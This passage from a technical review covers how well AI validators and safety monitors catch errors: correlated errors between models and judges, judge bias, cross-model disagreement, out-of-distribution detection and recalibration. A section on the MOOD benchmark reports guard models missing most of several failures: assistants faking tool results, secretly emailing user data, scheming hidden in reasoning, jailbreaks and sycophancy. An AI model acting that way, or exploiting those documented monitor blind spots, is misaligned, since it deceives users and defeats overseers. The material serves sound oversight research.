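Error correlation measures the overlap. Write 1 for every answer the model got wrong and 0 for the rest, then make a second list with 1 for every answer the validator misjudged. The error correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. If m and v are the error rates of the model and the validator, and b is the share of answers on which both err,

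φ = (b − mv) / √(m(1 − m) v(1 − v))

The model and each validator have an error rate of 0.20. The independent validator and the model are both wrong on a fraction b = 0.04 of inputs, so the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0. For the other validator, b = 0.14, so φ is (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.625.

Accuracy determines v but leaves b open, and the wrong share of accepted answers depends on b:

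wrong share = b / (1 − m − v + 2b)

With these error rates, b can be anything from 0 to 0.20. When b is 0, the validator rejects every wrong answer along with 200 right ones, so every answer it accepts is right. When b is 0.20, it accepts all 1,000 answers and is useless. Its accuracy is 80% in both cases. AUROC does differ between the two validators in the table, at 0.80 for the independent one and 0.61 for the other.

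A validator's errors can correlate highly with a model's even if the two haven't learned the same falsehoods. For example, a validator that accepts every answer is wrong exactly when the model is wrong, so its errors have a correlation of 1 with those of any imperfect model. To find shared falsehoods, researchers compare the answers that models give independently.

### How alike the mistakes are

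Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. The formula gives 0 and 0.625 for the two validators above, the same as φ. But it counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, which keeps the formula but defines agreement as the chance that both models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Agreement on a question is then at least 0.81 if both models give probability 0.9 to the same wrong option, and at most 0.18 if they give it to different wrong options.

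In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They took their data from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

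Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, and the researchers know of no public link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

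Random choice is a weak baseline, though. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so even models with quite different training might choose the same one. These figures therefore don't measure how much of the overlap in mistakes comes from shared data.

More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, even though their measure, CAPA, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for company and architecture. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

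Newer evidence from a different task is more reassuring. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether AI agents had met written requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, was often too strict about coding work and treated optional conditions as requirements. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors made by either judge, two independent judges that each err 20% of the time would overlap by 11%, and two that each err 30% of the time would overlap by 18%. The correlated validator in the example overlaps with its model by 54%. Strong models can therefore make fairly separate errors when they apply a standard instead of recalling a fact.

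### What shared errors do to judging

Goel and colleagues then tested whether a judge's similarity to a model affects the marks it gives that model. They had nine judge models mark free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without access to the correct answers, and measured how similar each judge was to each judged model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

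All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Some of this preference is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They caution that this does not establish causation. Doing so would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

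Kim and colleagues show how the bias arises when a judge relies on its own answers. They used one model's answers as the answer key and graded the other models against it. A model got credit whenever it made the same mistake as the judge, so models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company as the judge. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

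Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what this costs someone who uses the judge as a filter. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and calculated each judge's "verifier gain":

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − the model's own accuracy

For the two validators in the example, the gains are 14.1 and 4.1 percentage points. In the experiments, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of different models' solutions. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those they were judging, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell significantly as similarity rose.

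Shared errors may not fully explain why self-checking gains so little. The Qwen3 models already checked their work during problem solving in 96% of their outputs, and the DeepSeek models did so in 73%, which left fewer errors for a second check to catch.

### More judges, few extra opinions

Adding judges helps only if they bring new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average error correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

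n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, which was worse than its best member's 84.2%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

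Kohli checked whether the judges made the same errors because they found the same items hard. A simulation with independent judges predicted a panel accuracy of about 94%, 22 points above the real figure, and shared difficulty accounted for only 7% of that gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and items that people find easy may still be hard for language models.

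The judges may also share an interpretation of the task that differs from people's. Just over half of the mistakes that all nine judges made were false reports of a contradiction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading, and conventions that the human raters never wrote down as possible causes, but could not separate them.

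In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical exams, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Giving it retrieved documents with counter-evidence partly separated the wrong answers from the right ones, overturning 14% to 27% of the wrong and 3% to 6% of the right.

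### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement may still be a useful warning even if agreement proves little. Two studies from 2026 turn disagreement into a score that doesn't require answers already marked right or wrong.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues sampled several answers from each model and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They calculated three quantities for each question:

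- self-inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of the models in the comparison group
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-inconsistency

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.55 to the group's answers. Self-inconsistency is 0.05, which suggests a safe answer, but total uncertainty is 0.45, and 0.40 of that comes from disagreement between models.

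The group consisted of Gemma-2-9B, Granite-3.0-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers judged each in turn. To keep the comparison fair, they took two answers from each model for total uncertainty and ten from one model for self-inconsistency. The table gives the AUROC for five of their ten datasets, averaged over the judged models.

| Dataset | Self-inconsistency | Total uncertainty |
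|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.557 |

Each dataset contributed only 100 questions. The models answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, so the CoQA figures depend on roughly five wrong answers per model. Results on TruthfulQA are weak, as one would expect if models repeat the same falsehoods, but Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many differently worded correct answers.

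Sampling one model repeatedly was less informative than asking several models, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer across samples. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.84, while a single answer from each of the five models gave between 0.84 and 0.93.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid sampling altogether. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and they record the probability it gives to each token of that answer. Cross-model perplexity, or CMP, measures how unexpected the answer is to the second model:

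CMP = exp(−average of log p(token))

CMP is 10 if the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02, and 1.18 if it gives them 0.90 and 0.80. A related score, cross-model entropy (CME), averages how widely the second model spreads its probability at each token position, regardless of which token the first model chose there.

Each dataset had up to 15 model pairs, formed from seven Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. The next table covers pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first. Semantic entropy is a self-consistency method that samples ten answers from the first model, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

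| Warning signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| The second model's own answer differs | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| The second model is asked if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |

CMP clearly beat self-consistency on MMLU but lost to it on the other three tests, and CME had only a slight lead on one of them. Both use much less compute, since the second model reads the answer once and generates no text. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing final answers worked best on three of the four tests, by a wide margin in mathematics. The second model's direct verdicts were close to chance except in mathematics, so a small model's answers can contain useful information that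 its verdicts don't.

### A stronger second model or a different one

A validator often only needs to be a different model from the one it judges, but a stronger validator usually helps more. Hamidieh and colleagues used a single other model to judge Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. Even a model less than half Mistral-7B's size did better than self-inconsistency, and larger models did better still. The group of 7-to-9-billion-parameter models also helped to judge Qwen2.5-32B. Copies of the judged model with random noise added to their weights helped less than models from other families, so a real difference between the models seems to matter.

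On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found no relation between CMP's performance and how much more accurate the second model was, and they conclude that a different model of the same size suffices. On TriviaQA with a passage, however, CMP did better when the gap in accuracy was larger. When Qwen-7B, which was only one point more accurate, was used to check Mistral-7B's answers on this task, CMP's AUROC fell to 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana did not test second models that were less accurate than the first.

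Their detailed results, however, don't support simply choosing a validator from a different family. In seven cases, two larger models checked the same small model, one from its own family and one from another. CMP worked better with the model from the same family all seven times. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B was a better check on Llama-1B than Qwen-7B was (0.817 against 0.786), although Qwen-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly and Llama-3-8B only 62%.

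Wording is one likely reason, because CMP penalises any phrase the second model would not have used, even in a correct answer, and models from one family tend to phrase things alike. Comparing final answers largely avoids this problem. In the six cases where both figures are available for that method, the more accurate second model did better five times, whether or not it was from the same family as the first. Being from the same family therefore seems to help when using another model's probabilities, but knowledge matters more for checking its answers.

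### Failing on the same questions, giving the same wrong answers

Being similar to a model can help a validator recognise which questions the model tends to get wrong, but can make the validator worse at judging whether an answer is true. Both effects are possible because similar models may only fail on the same questions, or may also give the same wrong answers.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, puts these into one formula. Let each of two models be right with probability a, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors that comes from shared difficulty. Let q be the chance that two wrong answers are the same. For a pair, Liu's model then gives

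P(both right) = a² + ρa(1 − a)

P(same wrong answer) = q × [(1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a)]

Suppose a validator answers each question itself and accepts the model's answer if the two match. If there are 1,000 questions and both systems answer 80% of them correctly, four combinations show how the two kinds of similarity interact.

| Shared difficulty (ρ) | Wrong answers that coincide (q) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
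|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 640 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 720 | 12 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 90% | 640 | 36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 720 | 108 | 0.68 |

When the validator and model find the same questions hard, the validator solves more of the questions that the model solves, so it rejects fewer right answers. This shared difficulty improves the ranking if the two usually give different wrong answers, but makes it much worse if their wrong answers often coincide. The effect turns from helpful to harmful when q, the rate at which wrong answers coincide, passes (1 − a)/a, where a is accuracy. That threshold is 25% here and 11% for models that are right 90% of the time, so a given rate of coincidence becomes more harmful as models improve.

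Several results fit this account. Liu found that four models almost never gave the same wrong answer in competition mathematics, where a wrong answer could be almost any number. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, compared with 76.9% on GPQA, a graduate science exam, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, both of which are multiple-choice tests. Some of the shared mistakes on GPQA came from a common habit, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Lu and colleagues also found that checking by another model helped most in mathematics and logic, though this may be because answers in those subjects can be easier to check than to find.

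In a more specific test, Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models detected errors better on datasets where the models answered more of the same questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72. Disagreement was most informative where the models succeeded together and failed in different ways, as in the second row of the table. Where the models succeeded on different questions, they often disagreed even when the answer being checked was right. This result rests on about ten datasets, and the easiest ones, on which every model does well, strongly influence the correlation.

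A comparison by Xiao and colleagues, in which Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judged themselves and each other on MMLU, allows a direct test. Each model judged itself once and the other once, so averaging over both cancels Qwen's greater knowledge. When the validator received only the question, the average AUROC was 0.755 for self-judgment and 0.743 for judging the other model. When it also received the answer, the averages were 0.813 and 0.830. Being the same model therefore helped slightly with predicting difficulty and hurt slightly with checking answers. Their two smaller models, given only the question, also did slightly better on themselves (0.729 against 0.720). These differences are in the predicted directions but small enough to be chance.

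A validator that sees only the question can therefore benefit from resembling the model, as the better surrogates for GPT-4 apparently did. A validator that checks answers needs to know the same subjects as the model without having learned the same falsehoods. So the simplest form of the shared-data condition is poor advice for choosing a fact-checker. One trained on independent sources about the same subjects would be better than one trained on the model's own training data.

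None of these studies varied the training data. An experiment could do this by adding the same few hundred false statements to the training text of a small model and one validator. A second validator's text would get the correct versions, so both validators would cover the same subjects. If the first validator predicted which questions the model gets wrong as well as the second did, but accepted far more of the false statements when checking answers, the harm would come from the shared errors, not the shared subject matter.

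## Detecting and repairing a validator outside its range

Remedies for a failing validator differ mainly in the data and training they require. Some use only the unlabeled inputs the system already receives. Others need people to mark some answers from the new setting, and the most demanding involve retraining the validator. The hardest failure to catch occurs when the relationship between features and errors changes but the inputs still look familiar, because the least demanding checks detect only unfamiliar inputs.

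### Measuring the distance from the error data

A system can measure how far each input lies from the validator's error data and ignore the score when the input is too far away. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the familiar data spreads out:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations for the new input and μ is the average list for the error data. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

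To build the check, a developer runs the error data through the network, saves one layer's activations, and computes μ and Σ. The developer then measures d for a separate set of familiar inputs and picks a cut-off that only 1% of them exceed. When a new input's d exceeds the cut-off, the system ignores the validator and either passes the answer to a person or uses another score.

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is much larger because familiar inputs almost never have one activation high and the other low. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the 1% cut-off is 3.0, so the check accepts the first point and flags the second.

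Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, builds distance into the validator's output instead of adding a separate cut-off. With two outcomes, right and wrong, the formula is

P(right) = (2 + q)^(t·z₁) / ((2 + q)^(t·z₁) + (2 + q)^(t·z₂))

The network's raw scores for right and wrong are z₁ and z₂. The count q is the length of the unbroken run of nearest training examples that have the predicted label and that the network classified correctly. The nearness t goes from 1 for the closest inputs to 0 for inputs farther away than any in the held-out data. If the raw scores are 2 and 0 and q is 8, the output is 0.99 when t is 1, 0.91 when t is 0.5, and 0.50 when t is 0. An ordinary network with the same raw scores would output 0.88 at any distance.

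All such methods depend on what the network represents. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz compared many vision models in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* and found that how well Mahalanobis detectors work can change substantially with a model's pretraining data and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet-trained networks to test how well any detector could do with them. The classifier was trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real detector doesn't have, but it still could not clearly separate the harder unfamiliar collections from the familiar images. Using only the most informative directions among the features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for detecting one unfamiliar collection made the detector worse at detecting others, so a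 developer can't choose them in advance.

Better features would not remove every error. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, since the same input can come from either. A distance check does even worse when the link between inputs and outcomes changes, because every distance can stay the same.

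### Safety classifiers on failures they have not met

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark that most thoroughly tests adding such detectors to a trained monitor. The monitors are guard models, classifiers that estimate the chance that a conversation with an AI assistant is unsafe. They judge safety rather than correctness, but they too learn from labelled examples and can fail on unfamiliar ones.

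Companies train their guard models on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find failures that are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The set left out seven kinds of failure, which they used as tests. They used a judge model to check samples of the training data for each kind and found few matches, most of which they attributed to the judge's mistakes.

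Each monitor's cut-off was set to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations each monitor caught at that cut-off, with guard models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | Gives ordinary harmful replies | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
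| Jailbreaks | Answers disguised harmful requests | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or non-existent function worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly takes extra actions, such as emailing user data | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and hides it | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
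| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Steers the user into harmful behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but those averages include the familiar set. On the unfamiliar sets alone, the guard model caught less than a third of the failures, and the two detectors added about eight percentage points. These failures were new to the guard model's safety training, but the underlying pretrained model was probably trained on many examples of insecure code. The guard model still caught none of the insecure code, so broad pretraining did not make up for the missing labelled examples.

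The distance detector measured how far the guard model's activations at the last token were from those for safe training conversations. For the perplexity detector, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the text of safe conversations and measured how badly it predicted new ones. They combined the scores as

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

and chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. This kept the unfamiliar test sets out of the tuning.

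The detectors helped with different failures. Perplexity worked well on sycophancy, where many of the words are unusual flattery, but in a conversation with a faked tool result only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging over the whole text hides them. Distance gave the largest relative gains on conversations whose activations lay far from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations fell. No method tested caught even 20% of the failures in the two tool sets or the insecure code. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because their outputs were highly correlated.

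Adding detectors can help more than using a bigger guard model. With both detectors, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard model caught an average of 29.9% of the unfamiliar failures, while a 32-billion-parameter one without them caught 28.5%. But the gain varies, and for Gemma 2 27B the two detectors together added only 0.4 points, although the distance detector alone added 3.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also causes false alarms on harmless ones. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them, the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data cut its false alarms to 7.6%, and it still caught as many failures as before. But someone first had to confirm that the 20 were harmless. Once they are added, the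 detector mostly treats Swahili as familiar, so the system has to rely on a guard model that has learned nothing about unsafe conversations in Swahili. MOOD contains no such conversations, so the number the system would miss after this fix is unknown.

### Falling back on an untrained score

When an input is unfamiliar, a system can switch to a score that does not depend on the error data instead of withholding the answer. Stacey and colleagues tested this with a method called Hybrid Back-Off, which mixes their middle-layer probe with maximum sequence probability. It places the new input's Mahalanobis distance among those of the N training examples, finds its rank r from the nearest upwards, and computes

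R = r / (N + 1)

weight on the untrained score = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

The probe gets the remaining weight. For an input closer than any training example, the two scores count almost equally. At R = 0.3, the untrained score gets 80% of the weight, and beyond the median distance it gets 100%. The method therefore relies little on the probe even for familiar inputs. If those inputs are spread evenly over the ranks, the probe's average weight is only 12.5%.

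This table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B under the five training conditions of the ProbeDrift suite.

| Training data | Short answers: probe | Short: untrained | Short: hybrid | Long answers: probe | Long: untrained | Long: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
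| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the hybrid beats both of its parts in the first two rows. In the other three it matches the untrained score, which suggests that nearly all the inputs were beyond the median distance. It recovers most of what the probe lost by using the untrained score instead of the probe. After training on the mixture, it was slightly worse than the untrained score on Gemma-2-9B, at 0.61 against 0.64.

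On long answers the fallback is no better than chance, so the hybrid performs worse than the probe alone where the probe was useful. In distribution, the PRR falls from 0.32 to 0.20 on Llama and from 0.32 to 0.03 on Gemma. A developer should therefore test the fallback on the relevant type of answer before relying on it. Disagreement between models is another possible fallback, since it needs no marked answers either.

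The method also uses each score's rank within the whole test set, so in this form it can't score answers one at a time as they arrive. It can't respond to a changed link on familiar-looking inputs either, because their distances are small and a probe that now ranks answers in the wrong order still gets up to half the weight.

### What a few marked answers can repair

Marks from the new setting are the only direct evidence that the link has changed, and few are needed to detect the change. The company in the earlier example wanted at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, but the rate rose to 25% when customers asked about a new product. Suppose reviewers mark 50 randomly chosen accepted answers, and the company investigates if eight or more are wrong. An error rate of 5% would trigger an investigation about 0.3% of the time, while a rate of 25% would trigger one about 95% of the time.

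Repairing a validator requires more correctness labels. The usual method is to fit a new calibrator to scores and labels from the new setting, because one fitted to old data may not work there. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), image classifiers calibrated on two digit datasets had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.015 on those datasets and 0.162 on a third.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two approaches meant to avoid the need for new marks. One is importance weighting, and the other alters the old marked examples to imitate a generic shift. Both still use marks from the old setting, so neither can correct for a change in the link.

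Most calibrators can repair probabilities but not a broken ranking, because they never map a higher score to a lower probability. The validator that scored answers by length gave short answers 0.90 and long ones 0.40. In the new field that order was wrong, since 50% of the short answers and 85% of the long ones were right. Isotonic calibration has to keep the short answers at least as high as the long ones, so its best fit gives both 0.675. The ECE falls from 0.425 to zero, but the AUROC rises only from 0.30 to 0.50, which means the validator no longer misleads but can't help choose between answers.

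A calibrator that bins scores can change their order. It could give short answers 0.50 and long ones 0.85, which would raise the AUROC to 0.70. This works only because the reversal is so regular. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores in the new field, no function of the score can separate them.

The number of marked answers needed depends on how flexible the calibrator is and how precise the probabilities must be. If a bin contains 100 marked answers and 60 are right, its true accuracy probably lies between 50% and 70%, and ten such bins require 1,000 marked answers. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it can work with fewer, but it is inaccurate if the true relation between score and accuracy isn't S-shaped. Xiao and colleagues needed roughly 700 marked answers to recalibrate their general validator on trivia.

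Schmaltz's validator gives more cautious probabilities when there are few comparable examples. It does this with a standard bound on how far the distribution of scores in a sample of n can be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the largest error is at most

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

The same bound gives the number of marked answers needed to choose a cut-off. With 100 wrong answers marked, reviewers can estimate the share of wrong answers that score above any cut-off to within 0.14. Estimating it to within 0.05 takes 738 wrong answers. If only a quarter of the model's answers are wrong, reviewers would have to mark nearly 3,000 answers to find 738 wrong ones.

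Like conformal prediction, recalibration can be right on average across a mix of subjects but wrong for one of them. The marks also go out of date if the model or its users change again.

### Choosing the marked examples

A validator can learn more from new marks if it uses the inputs themselves and not just an old score. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a validator for robots that must find an object from a spoken or written description. A vision-language model picks the object, and a mistake such as confusing disinfectant with hairspray can be dangerous. The validator looks up similar cases in a set of marked examples and uses them to estimate how likely the choice is to be right.

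The validator measures similarity between the descriptions, between description and image, and between the images. Each comparison gives an example a weight of exp(−10 × distance), and the validator multiplies the three weights. An example at a distance of 0.1 on all three has a weight of 0.05, while one at 0.3 has a weight of 0.0001. The starting assumptions count as much as one full-weight example, so they mostly determine the result when no recorded example is similar. Isotonic calibration then adjusts the probabilities.

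Zhang and colleagues varied the source of the marked examples. RefCOCO and RefCOCOg contain everyday photographs, RoboRefIt contains scenes for robots, and VG3000 is a varied selection from a large public image collection. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for choices made by Molmo, a model that points at objects. Higher values are better within each column.

| Source of marked examples | RefCOCO, test A | RefCOCO, test B | RefCOCOg | RoboRefIt, test A | RoboRefIt, test B |
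|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 49.4 |
| RefCOCO | 80.9 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 53.2 | 55.7 |
| RefCOCOg | 77.3 | 57.9 | 59.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| RoboRefIt | 69.3 | 44.9 | 46.8 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| VG3000 | 74.8 | 51.1 | 55.9 | 58.8 | 63.1 |

Examples from the same source as the test worked best in four of the five columns and were less than a point behind in the fifth. The mismatch matters most for the robot scenes, where everyday photographs gave less than half the improvement that matching examples did. Robot scenes were of little or no use for judging choices in everyday photographs. The validator falls back towards the model's own prediction when it finds no similar examples, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a safe floor, but it can still make results slightly worse. With robot scenes as the examples, the share of correctly identified objects fell by 0.8 points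 on RefCOCO's test A and by 0.6 on RefCOCOg.

The varied VG3000 set improved every result and worked better than both collections of everyday photographs on the robot scenes. It is a reasonable substitute when nobody can collect labeled examples from the new setting. The method was already effective with 3% of the available examples, about 1,000 images. More data steadily improved the ranking but improved calibration less.

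These results are more encouraging than those from ordinary recalibration, because new examples can change the ranking as well as the probabilities. But the method can't help if the similar examples on record predate a change of link, because it would find many close matches and give a confident answer based on outdated marks.

### Training for shifts in advance

The other option is to train the validator on more kinds of input, so that fewer are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of MOOD's seven failure types to the guard model's training data and testing the model on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, the average share of failures caught rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, a bigger gain than the detectors gave.

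Some of the test sets resemble each other, though, so a guard model can improve on one by training on a similar one, without learning to handle new failures in general. For example, learning about missing tools helps with hidden tool calls. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained six guard models for each test, adding only one of the other failure types to each, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Together, the six caught 47.0% of failures on average. A single model trained on all the other types caught many more cases of scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but fewer jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%).

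Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training helps with some unfamiliar failures, but not reliably. Their comparison may understate its value, because they allowed the single model to flag only 1% of safe conversations, while six models that each flag 1% could together flag up to 6%. Varied training can also reduce detection, as it did for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which caught 72.0% of controlling conversations after narrow training and 68.6% after varied training.

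Developers can also create shifts artificially. Elder, Arnold and colleagues did this in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (2021) for classifiers of tabular data, such as bank records. They started with a validator that estimates a classifier's accuracy on a batch of unlabeled cases, then trained another model to predict how far off that estimate would be. A user might then see an estimated accuracy of 80%, give or take 6 points.

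To simulate a shift, they split a dataset in two by the value of one feature, such as age, and drew the training data mostly from one part and the later data mostly from the other. Varying the proportions produced cases ranging from no shift to no overlap. They trained the error-predicting model on many such cases from 14 datasets and tested it on a fifteenth. Its most useful inputs came from classifiers trained to distinguish the training data from the later data.

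Elder and colleagues scored the margins of error with a penalty for being too narrow or too wide. For their main validator, the best standard method had a penalty of 1.89. Rescaling the standard margins on simulated shifts lowered it to 1.77, and the trained model lowered it to 1.33. On a second kind of simulated shift, which removed cases similar or dissimilar to a randomly chosen one, the penalties were 1.29, 1.15 and 0.97. The model had not trained on this second kind of shift, so some of what it had learned carried over to it.

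Both kinds of shift changed only the mix of cases, though, and left each case's correct label unchanged, so training on them cannot teach a validator what happens when the link between cases and labels changes. Simulated shifts can also prepare a validator for the wrong problem. Han and Zhang's validator, trained on adversarial images, detected the effects of attacks well but did worse than the classifier's own confidence on ordinary blur and noise. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on selected unusual inputs, doesn't teach it to recognise whether an input comes from a different source.

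A developer could also simulate changes in the link between features and errors by training the validator on several fields where the same features predict errors differently. This would help only if the unmarked input revealed which field it came from. When short and long answers look the same in two fields, even a validator trained on both would have to give an average score, and only new marks could show which rule applies.
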